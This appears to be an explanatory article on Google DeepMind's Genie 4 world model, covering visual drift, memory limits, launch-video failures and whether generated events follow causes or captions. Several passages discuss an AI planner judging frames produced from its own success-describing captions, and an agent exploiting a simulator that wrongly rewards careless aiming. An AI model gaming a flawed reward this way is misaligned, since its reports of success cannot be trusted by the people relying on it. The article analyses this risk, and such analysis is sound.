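Suppose that brightness runs from 0 to 255 and each frame makes the uniform 0.01 points too light, which nobody could see. At 24 frames per second, the total error would be:

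| Treatment of earlier errors | ρ | After 10 seconds | After 60 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model corrects 1% per frame | 0.99 | 0.9 points | 1.0 points |
| The model copies them | 1 | 2.4 points | 14.4 points |
| The model exaggerates them by 0.2% per frame | 1.002 | 3.1 points | 84 points |

These numbers are invented, but they show why a short clip is weak evidence about a long session. After ten seconds, all three uniforms look navy, but after a minute, one is unchanged, one is slightly lighter and one is a different blue. If the errors were equally likely to lighten or darken the uniform, they would mostly cancel out, and even the model that copies them would typically be off by only about 0.4 points after a minute.

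Errors in the number of objects are more abrupt. A vague dark shape behind the inspector may be a shadow in one frame and look a little like a second uniform in the next. Once a frame clearly shows two inspectors, the most natural continuation also has two. The generator then preserves the error just as it would a change the user had requested.

### Training on real frames and running on generated ones

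Whether a generator corrects its errors depends largely on its training. In a common method called teacher forcing, the model receives real earlier frames and learns to predict the next one:

p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

When the model runs, it has to continue from its own frames, marked here with a hat:

p(x̂ₜ | x̂₁, …, x̂ₜ₋₁)

Researchers call this mismatch exposure bias. Uniforms in real footage don't gradually turn lighter by mistake, so the model never practices turning one back to navy. Another method, diffusion forcing, adds random noise to the earlier frames during training. The model then learns to work from an imperfect history, but random noise doesn't look much like the model's own mistakes.

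Self Forcing, which Xun Huang and colleagues published in 2025, narrows the gap by making training resemble use:

1. The model generates a whole short clip, continuing each time from its own frames and its own cached history.
2. The training procedure judges the finished clip as a whole, by how closely clips like it match real videos or the output of a stronger model.
3. It adjusts the model to reduce the difference.

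Training now penalizes the model for an early mistake that spoils later frames. Generating every training clip this way would normally take too much computation, so the researchers used a model that removes noise in only a few steps and traced the corrections back through just one of them.

On VBench, which LongLive also used, Self Forcing scored 84.31 when it generated frames in groups and 84.26 when it generated them one at a time. Wan2.1, the much slower model it started from, also scored 84.26. The small difference between Self Forcing's two scores is more informative here, because generating single frames takes more steps and gives errors more chances to build up. Models trained with teacher forcing or diffusion forcing lost quality when they switched to single frames.

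However, the method trained on clips of about five seconds, and Huang and colleagues acknowledge that quality still declines in much longer videos. A one-minute Genie 4 session is twelve times as long as those clips. Partly to address this problem, LongLive's training continues the model's own output for up to a minute.

Self Forcing also improves picture quality more than memory. In a five-second clip, the woman in the raincoat hardly has time to leave the view and return, so such clips do little to train the model to keep her coat yellow while it is out of view. DeepMind has not disclosed whether Genie 4's training uses Self Forcing or anything similar.

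### How far back the model can look

A generator with no remaining record of the raincoat can't restore it, however well it corrects small errors. Genie 2 could remember what parts of the world outside the view looked like for about ten seconds at most, according to TechTalks' *The promise and limitations of DeepMind’s Genie 3* (2025). The user in the station example looks at the train for about that long.

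Genie 3 extended this considerably. Parker-Holder and Fruchter say its visual memory reaches back up to one minute and its worlds stay largely consistent for several minutes. Both can be true because a building that remains in view appears in every new frame, so the model always has a recent example to copy. But if the user left the building behind 90 seconds ago, it appears in none of the frames from the last minute. Genie 3's published frames of the trees beside an ancient gate cover only 40 seconds, so they fall within the one-minute memory.

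DeepMind calls this consistency an emergent capability, meaning that it arose from training without a component designed to provide it. Parker-Holder and Fruchter contrast Genie 3 with NeRFs and Gaussian splatting, which build an explicit 3D representation of a scene that can be viewed from any angle. These techniques keep a tower square because they store its shape. Genie 3 has to generate the same shape again each time the tower appears, but it can also generate a world that changes as the user acts.

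A longer memory takes more computing time. If a user returns to a place after a minute, Genie 3 has to find the relevant information from a minute earlier, and it has to repeat this search several times per second as new inputs arrive. In the interview with heise online, Parker-Holder said that the combination of long-term memory, high resolution and broad generality makes real-time operation so demanding.

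Much less is known about Genie 4, because the length of its rolling window is not public. If the window is as long as Genie 3's memory, it would cover nearly all of a one-minute session, and the woman in the raincoat would never drop out of it. Any change to her coat would then come from accumulated errors or from the model failing to use the right earlier frame, even though that frame was still in memory. If the window is shorter, another likely cause would be that the frames showing her coat had dropped out of it.

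### Longer sessions, complex edits and movement

Google DeepMind says on its product page that drift becomes more noticeable with longer simulations, multiple complex prompt edits, and navigation through the scene. DeepMind doesn't explain why, but the way such generators work suggests a reason for each.

Errors can grow over more frames in longer sessions. Longer sessions also push the oldest frames out of a rolling window, and these are often the most valuable because they are closest to the user's description or image. LongLive permanently keeps its first frames for this reason, but it isn't known whether Genie 4 does the same.

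Until the user types something, the model's best guess is nearly always that the next frame will resemble the last. An edit forces the model to depart from that pattern, and other details may change along with the requested one. Suppose a user cares about ten details, such as the number of inspectors and the colour of the train, and each has a 99% chance of staying the same after an edit. If the details are independent, all ten stay the same 90% of the time after one edit, but only 74% of the time after three. Complex edits probably lower that 99% chance, since they affect more of the scene. If the planner splits a request into five captions, the text may change five times, with a risk to the scene each time.

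Navigation creates difficulties even if the user never types anything. When the camera turns away from objects and then back, the model has to reproduce them from memory. When the user walks around the end of the train, the model has to generate a side that no frame has shown, and keep that side consistent from then on.

Details can also be lost with distance, even when their subject stays in view. A passenger at the far end of the platform may be only 15 pixels tall, too small to have a face, so the model generates one as the user approaches. If the user then walks away, the passenger shrinks to 15 pixels again, and once the close-up frames have left the window, no record of the face remains. The model may generate a different one when the user approaches again.

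These conditions usually occur together. A user who explores for a minute while typing several requests is using Genie 4 as DeepMind intends, but this is also when its worlds are least stable. DeepMind gives no figures on its page for how quickly worlds drift under any of these conditions. Someone who wants the woman to keep her yellow raincoat can improve the odds by staying near her and mentioning the raincoat again in later prompts, although the next examples suggest that even written details don't always last.

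### Failures in the launch footage

Viewers found several apparent failures in DeepMind's own launch video. Popular AI collected three of them on 30 October from a discussion on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers:

- In a sequence with dragons, a second castle appears as the camera moves.
- A castle tower changes from square to round between about 0:29 and 0:40.
- In a scene with two people on a motorcycle in Hong Kong, a rider who starts without a helmet later has one.

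The motorcycle is the clearest case because the prompt is public. It specifies that the male driver wears no helmet and the female passenger behind him wears an open-face one. The model may have transferred the passenger's helmet to the driver, or it may have followed its training videos, in which most people on motorcycles presumably wear helmets. Either way, specifying in the world description that the driver wears no helmet didn't prevent the change.

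The second castle is more ambiguous. The axolotl prompt rules out a third axolotl, but DeepMind's published prompt for a dragon race asks for "a huge castle with catapults on its walls" without ruling out another. A second castle would be a failure if it appeared where the user had already seen empty ground, but not if it had been behind a mountain all along.

All three examples concern whether the rest of the world stays the same. None shows whether something a user added by live prompt was still there after the user looked away. The porcupine video on X doesn't show that either. The mouse keeps its wings as it flies and lands on the cup, but the description of the clip doesn't mention the camera turning away from the mouse and back.

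The examples don't show how often such failures happen. A company normally chooses good recordings for a launch, so the failures in these recordings suggest that they are not rare. But DeepMind also shortened the sequences, and a cut can hide the moment when a tower changed shape or make two different towers look like the same one. As Popular AI points out, the failures don't prove that Genie 4 lacks an internal representation of space, because it could have one and still lose details from it.

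### Testing the three requirements separately

The footage predates the wider release that Rivas and Kumar announced on 18 November, which let subscribers and developers run their own tests. DeepMind's product page lists no score for Genie 4 on any benchmark of memory or consistency, and ordinary video scores are a poor substitute. VBench's consistency scores are higher when frames resemble one another, so a user who turns from the inspector to the train lowers the score even if the world is stable, while a raincoat that wrongly changes colour in the distance hardly affects it.

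Popular AI proposes a more direct test, in which the tester places an object behind a wall, moves away, returns, and checks whether it is the same object in the same place. The newsletter also recommends counting failures over many runs, including the unattractive ones. For the woman in the raincoat, a test along these lines could work as follows:

1. Start every run from the same image and world description, and replay the same recorded key presses.
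2. In half the runs, send the prompt that adds the woman. In the other half, send nothing.
3. Turn away for 5, 20 or 40 seconds, then turn back.
4. Record whether she appeared, whether she is still the same, and whether anything on a fixed list of other details has changed.

The runs without a prompt are necessary because details drift even without one. Suppose the inspector changes in 30 of 100 runs with the prompt and in 20 of 100 without it. Only the difference of 10 percentage points could be a side effect of adding the woman. With only 100 runs of each kind, the margin of error on that difference is about 12 points, so it could also be due to chance. 凤凰网 reports a price of about $6.05 a minute, so these 200 one-minute runs would cost roughly $1,210.

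Persistence should be counted only among the runs in which the woman appeared. If she appears in 90 of the 100 runs and stays unchanged in 63 of those 90, the prompt works 90% of the time and its result lasts in 70% of the runs where it works. A single success rate of 63% would not show which of the two rates needs improvement.

Testers could also estimate how long Genie 4's memory lasts, without access to its internals, by varying how long they look away. If the woman nearly always looks the same after 20 seconds but rarely after 40, the useful part of the window probably ends between the two. Testers should check a detail that no text mentions, such as the pattern on her bag. The word "yellow" may still be in the prompt or in one of Gemini's captions, so Genie 4 could give her a yellow raincoat again without any memory of her.

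## Whether events follow from causes or only from the words

In one of DeepMind's sample worlds, a robot arm dispenses liquid from a pipette into a lab plate. If the liquid lands in the right well, that may be because the arm was in the right place or because the text mentioned liquid in a well. The two cases would look the same on screen, even in a world without drift.

### Plausible events and causally faithful ones

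An event is plausible if it looks like something that could happen. It is causally faithful if it also depends on the action as it would in reality. A viewer can judge plausibility from one clip but needs at least two to judge causal faithfulness, because that depends on what would have happened after a different action.

Let s be the starting scene, a₁ a well-aimed action and a₂ a badly aimed one. The benefit of aiming well is

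D = P(success | s, a₁) − P(success | s, a₂)

A world model is faithful for this pair of actions if both probabilities, and therefore D, are about the same in the model as in reality. A generator that showed a clean transfer whatever the action could make every clip look perfect, but its D would be zero.

Film planning needs only plausible events. A director trying out a shot wants the watermelon to burst when the script calls for it, even if the fall was too short to break it, so it helps that a text prompt can override the cause.

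For a robot in training, events that follow only from the words are a defect, because the robot learns from the difference between good and bad actions. Testing a finished robot also requires events to follow from causes, since a test that every robot passes can't identify the bad ones. *World Model for Robot Learning* (2026), a survey of the field, concludes that realism alone isn't enough for evaluation and that simulated runs have to track what happens on real robots.

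Google DeepMind promises "plausible cause-and-effect sequences" on its product page. Hadsell, Rivas and Qi make a stronger claim in their launch post's summary, where they also list "advanced physics". Popular AI objects that the launch examples come without a reproducible benchmark comparing Genie 4's predictions with measured motion. One watermelon bursting believably doesn't show that mass, force and momentum stay consistent across hundreds of variations.

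DeepMind made bolder claims about earlier versions. In 2024, it showed Genie 2 videos that began with the same frame but continued with different player actions, and presented them as counterfactual experience for training agents. The abstract of DeepMind's NeurIPS talk says that Genie 3's promptable world events let users "model counterfactuals". The Genie 2 videos show that different actions lead to different futures, but they don't show whether those futures are correct. According to *Towards Interactive Video World Modeling* (2026), another survey, current systems still rely mainly on statistical correlations, so they may generate convincing futures with the wrong causes and effects.

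### The self-confirming loop

In Leiphone, Zheng Jiamei argues that Genie 4 and Gemini could end up confirming each other's mistakes. With a real robot arm, position, contact force and friction determine whether a grasp holds. Genie 4 doesn't calculate these quantities as a physics engine would, so a convincing grasp doesn't prove that the fingers would have held the object. The argument then runs as follows:

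1. The text that Genie 4 receives describes a successful result.
2. This text can make Genie 4 show success even when the action would have failed.
3. Gemini judges from the generated picture whether the action succeeded.
4. No independent check or physics engine corrects Gemini's judgement.
5. The loop can therefore confirm itself, because the text produces the picture and the picture then counts as proof that the action worked.

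Zheng compares this to a match in which AI is both player and referee. The conclusion follows if all four premises hold, but it concerns only what can happen, not how often it does. Nobody has publicly demonstrated the whole loop in Genie 4.

DeepMind has confirmed part of the first premise by stating that Argon's steps reach Genie 4 as text captions. But it has not published the captions, and their wording matters because a caption can describe only an attempt ("The robot reaches for the piece") or include the result ("the robot places the piece on the next square"). In the Scrabble loop Rao describes, Argon's prompts do include results, such as which areas are now empty, and Argon then judges the frames those prompts produced.

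No one has publicly tested the second premise on Genie 4. It is plausible because users write live prompts to make things happen. When a user types that a mouse grows wings, nothing in the scene has to cause it. It is less clear whether a caption would also override a visibly bad aim.

Other world models sometimes show success even when the text describes failure. In one example from *MiraBench* (2026), a benchmark for robot world models, the text said that a robot fails to lift a milk carton, but the generated video showed the robot grasping and lifting it cleanly. The researchers attribute this to training videos in which most attempts succeed. If they are right, the problem is broader than Zheng's argument suggests, and removing every mention of success from the captions might not solve it.

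*World Models Dream of Success* (2026) measures how common such errors are in Cosmos Policy, a model that predicts both video and a "value", a numerical estimate of how well the task will go. On 231 failed attempts, the released model's video showed success 58.0% of the time, and its value estimate was too high 71.4% of the time. The researchers' fix reduced the value errors to 28.1%, but the video errors only to 45.0%. A planner that judges outcomes from the frames would depend on the video, which improved less.

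The third premise, that Gemini judges from the picture, is based on press accounts of the planning loop. The fourth is also unconfirmed, because DeepMind has not said whether Genie 4 has an independent check.

Even if every premise holds, Gemini's check is mainly useful for detecting when Genie 4 fails to follow a caption, for instance if the robot's hand never reaches the piece. The check is much less likely to detect when Genie 4 follows a caption but should have shown a different outcome.

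### A badly aimed pipette in numbers

Zheng illustrates the danger with two pipette movements from the same starting state, one on target and one clearly off to the side. The success rates below are invented and don't come from Genie 4.

| Condition | Well-aimed | Badly aimed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome depends on the aim | 95% | 10% | 85 points |
| Caption describes success | 97% | 93% | 4 points |

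The difference that an agent could learn from falls from 85 points to 4. Someone who tested only well-aimed movements would barely notice the error, because 97% is close to the correct 95%. The error is large only for bad movements, which demonstrations seldom include.

A smaller difference also takes many more attempts to detect. With a difference of 85 points, five attempts of each kind would give a statistically significant result more than 80% of the time. With a difference of 4 points, the agent would need roughly 460 attempts of each kind for about the same chance of a significant result.

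The agent may even learn the wrong behaviour. Suppose a careful attempt takes six seconds and a careless one takes five, so that the arm can make 10 careful or 12 careless attempts per minute:

| Wells filled per minute | Careful | Careless |
|---|---|---|
| In reality | 9.5 | 1.2 |
| In the generated world | 9.7 | 11.2 |

An agent rewarded for speed would choose to aim carelessly in the generated world. Aiming the same way in a real laboratory, it would fill 1.2 wells per minute instead of 9.5.

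### A test with one changed action

Zheng proposes testing for this by keeping the starting state fixed, changing one action, and checking whether the outcome changes as it should. Varying the caption as well would separate the effect of the words from that of the action:

1. Start every run from the same image and world description.
2. Aim the pipette well in half the runs and badly in the other half.
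3. Within each half, use a caption that describes success in some runs and one that describes only the attempt in the others.
4. Repeat all four combinations many times and record the success rates.
5. Carry out the same two movements on a real arm or in a physics engine, and compare the results.

If the caption raises the success rate but the aim hardly changes it, the words are determining the outcome. If bad aim lowers the success rate about as much as it does on the real arm, whatever the caption says, Genie 4 is causally faithful for this task. The repetitions matter because, as *StressDream* (2026) points out, the same actions can have several possible futures, so one success and one failure could be chance.

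This test is currently hard to run on Genie 4 because DeepMind documents no way to send exact movements to a robot's joints. Testers could describe the bad aim in words, but then the action would also be text, and the test is supposed to separate actions from text.

A simpler version could use the navigation keys. On the Victorian tea table from the video on X, the tester could steer the mouse into a cup in half the runs and well past it in the other half, typing "the cup tips over" at the same moment each time. If the cup tips equally often in both halves, the prompt is responsible. This test needs no laboratory, because everyone knows a mouse can't knock over a cup without touching it, but it would reveal little about finer questions of force and friction.

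The comparison in step 5 has to come from outside the generated world. In a real laboratory, a technician who doubts a video can weigh the plate, but Genie 4 has no liquid to weigh. If Genie 4 shows liquid in the well because of the caption, even a perfect observer of the frames will report a full well, and adding more observers won't help. An attentive observer might notice that the pipette was beside the well, unless Genie 4 had also moved the pipette to fit the caption.

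For the checkers experiment, Zheng suggests using a separate program to check piece positions, legal moves and who has won. The rules of checkers don't depend on Genie 4, but the program would still have to get the positions from the generated board. It could catch an illegal move, but it couldn't detect that a real robot would have dropped a piece. Zheng acknowledges more generally that a checking program that relies entirely on incorrect generated states can share their bias.

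*WorldGym* is evidence that judging by pictures can still work. Its researchers tested robot control programs in a generated world and had a vision-language model, which takes both pictures and text, score the results. The success rates correlated highly with those of real robots. But this generator took the robot's actions as input, and the researchers had real results for comparison. Judging by pictures alone is more useful once someone has shown that the pictures follow the actions.

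*WMEval* (2026) comes closest to the changed-action test for interactive worlds. It ran matching action sequences in a physics simulator and six interactive world models, across nine scenes, and found failures that measures of video quality and visual similarity alone had missed.

*DreamTrue* (2026) makes a similar comparison for robots, using 240 action sequences from four control programs. A physics simulator established which sequences succeeded, and people judged the generated videos. The baseline world model's success rates were off by an average of 12.92 percentage points, and it often showed a completed task after a failed grasp. A line fitted to the results suggests that a program that never succeeded would appear to succeed about 9% of the time. Further training to make the model follow actions more faithfully reduced the average error to 7.08 points, so the bias can be at least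 partly corrected.

### Testing robots in a Veo simulator

Google DeepMind has also compared a generated world with real robots, in an earlier project that didn't use Genie. In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025), its Gemini Robotics Team adapted Veo 2, a Google video generator, to predict what a two-armed robot's four cameras would show, given the current picture and the robot's next poses. The "policy", the program that controls the robot, then chose its next movements based on the generated pictures, and this cycle continued for eight seconds. People scored each video as a success or failure.

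The team tested eight versions of its policy on five tasks, such as putting a brown bar into the top pocket of a lunch bag. The tests used 80 combinations of scene and instruction, and some instructions had typing errors or were in another language. The whole project included more than 1,600 trials on real robots for comparison. In familiar scenes, the simulator ranked the eight policies accurately, and its success rates had a strong linear correlation with the real ones.

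The team then used an image editor to make the scenes less familiar by adding a coloured cloth as the background, a small soft toy, a large soft toy, or a new object for the robot to handle. They also built real copies of the edited scenes. For the policy that had performed best in familiar scenes, the simulator predicted that the toys would hurt performance least, the background more, and the new object most. The results of the real trials largely matched these predictions, with a Pearson correlation of 0.86 between predicted and real success rates, where 1 would mean a perfect straight-line relationship.

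The team also reports a ranking error, the mean maximum rank violation:

MMRV = (1/n) × Σᵢ maxⱼ |Rᵢ − Rⱼ| × Vᵢⱼ

Here n is the number of policies or conditions, Rᵢ is the real success rate of policy or condition i, and Vᵢⱼ is 1 if the simulator ranks i and j in the wrong order and 0 otherwise. Suppose three policies have real success rates of 80%, 60% and 50%, and the simulator swaps the last two. The largest violations for the three policies are 0, 0.10 and 0.10, so the MMRV is about 0.07. The four edits gave an MMRV of 0.06, so the simulator ranked at least one pair in the wrong order, but probably a pair with similar real success rates.

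These two figures compare only four kinds of edit for one policy, which is very little data. Four pairs of unrelated numbers would give a correlation at least as strong, positive or negative, about one time in seven. The comparison of eight policies in familiar scenes is better evidence.

The simulator's errors differ from those in Zheng's argument. It underestimated success rates, both in familiar scenes and for the best policy in edited ones. Individual runs could still have shown false successes, as long as false failures outnumbered them. In one video, an object appeared from nowhere while the gripper was handling another. The team acknowledges that interactions with a lot of contact are still difficult, particularly with small objects.

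The safety tests provide more direct evidence that outcomes can follow from actions. After the instruction "Quick, grab the red block!", the simulated gripper touched a person's hand. After the instruction "close the laptop", the robot closed the laptop with scissors still inside. The instructions mentioned neither the hand nor the scissors, and the team reproduced both behaviours on a real robot with props.

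These results show that a video generator can be accurate enough to compare robots when it receives their movements directly. They don't apply to Genie 4 in the Argon experiment, where it receives captions instead. A simulator can also rank policies correctly while understating the differences between them. In the invented pipette example, careful aiming still has the higher simulated success rate, 97% against 93%, but the understated gap would lead an agent that cares about speed to make the wrong choice.

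### Scores for physical correctness

*Mundo* (2026), a paper on customizable world models, measures how far generated motion departs from a physical simulation. One metric, trajectory IoU, is the overlap between an object's path in the video and in the simulation, from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (a perfect match).

| Generators | What they receive | Trajectory IoU |
|---|---|---|
| Text-conditioned, such as MiniMax H3 | a description of the interaction | below 0.3 |
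| Competing systems driven by Mundo's simulation | simulated motion | 0.51 to 0.78 |

The text-conditioned generators also placed objects more than 90 pixels from where they should have been, although the researchers describe the videos as visually appealing. Part of this error is unavoidable, because a sentence can't specify an exact path. "The ball rolls into the blocks" fits many speeds and angles, so a generator could produce correct physics and still score badly. Genie 4 would have the same problem if a planner described a robot's movements only in captions.

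*Mundo* doesn't include a score for Genie 4 among these results. *World Models' Last Exam in Physics* (2026) offers a format that testers could adapt for Genie 4. It has 40 controlled tasks in nine categories, including mechanics, optics and fluids, and each task supplies an opening picture and a prompt. Software extracts physical quantities from the videos, so a good-looking result isn't enough. The paper compares eight video generators using 1,280 videos.

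### Training grounds and understanding

Google DeepMind calls the ability to explore unlimited realistic environments "a key stepping stone on the path to AGI" (artificial general intelligence). It argues that training and testing agents in more realistic worlds brings them closer to working in the physical world, and describes the Argon experiment as opening "an infinite playground for robotics simulations". Generated worlds could also provide rare or dangerous situations. Waymo, the driverless-car company, uses the same underlying model as Genie 3 to simulate a tornado or an elephant on the road, according to heise online.

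The accuracy such a world needs depends on its use. To test whether a car's software recognises an elephant, the elephant mainly has to look right. A test of whether the car stops in time requires the stopping distance to change correctly with speed, braking and the road surface. Training an agent requires even more accuracy, because an agent that tries thousands of actions will tend to find and exploit those that the simulator wrongly rewards, such as careless aiming.

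DeepMind's argument holds for robots only if actions that work better in Genie 4 also work better in reality, at least for the task in question. The physics doesn't have to be perfect, since the Veo simulator ranked policies well despite its errors. The most direct evidence would be a robot that performs better in reality after practising in Genie 4, but DeepMind reports no such result on its product page.

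For one physically demanding task, Google's developers used a physics engine, MuJoCo, instead. Rao describes how Argon taught Spot, a four-legged robot, to open a pedal bin and throw away drink cans. Argon first built a copy of the bin in MuJoCo and practised balancing Spot on three legs there before the real robot stepped on the pedal. This was before Genie 4's launch, so it doesn't show that the developers compared the two and preferred MuJoCo.

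Eric Hal Schwartz objects to the AGI claim in TechRadar's *Google says its new Genie 4 model is a 'key stepping stone'*, an opinion piece from 31 October. He calls Genie 4 an extraordinary piece of technology, but according to the headline, creating convincing fake worlds doesn't mean AI understands the real one. The reasoning is sound, because a generator that ignored every action could still produce convincing clips. It shows that such clips can't prove understanding, but not that Genie 4 lacks it.

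Schwartz's objection and DeepMind's case for training can both be right. Pilots can learn from a flight simulator that doesn't understand flying, because the simulated aircraft responds correctly to the controls. If "understanding" means predicting how outcomes change with actions, the changed-action test would provide evidence of whether Genie 4 understands. If it means something closer to human thought, even a perfect score wouldn't settle that question, but a robot could still learn to use a pipette in a Genie 4 world.
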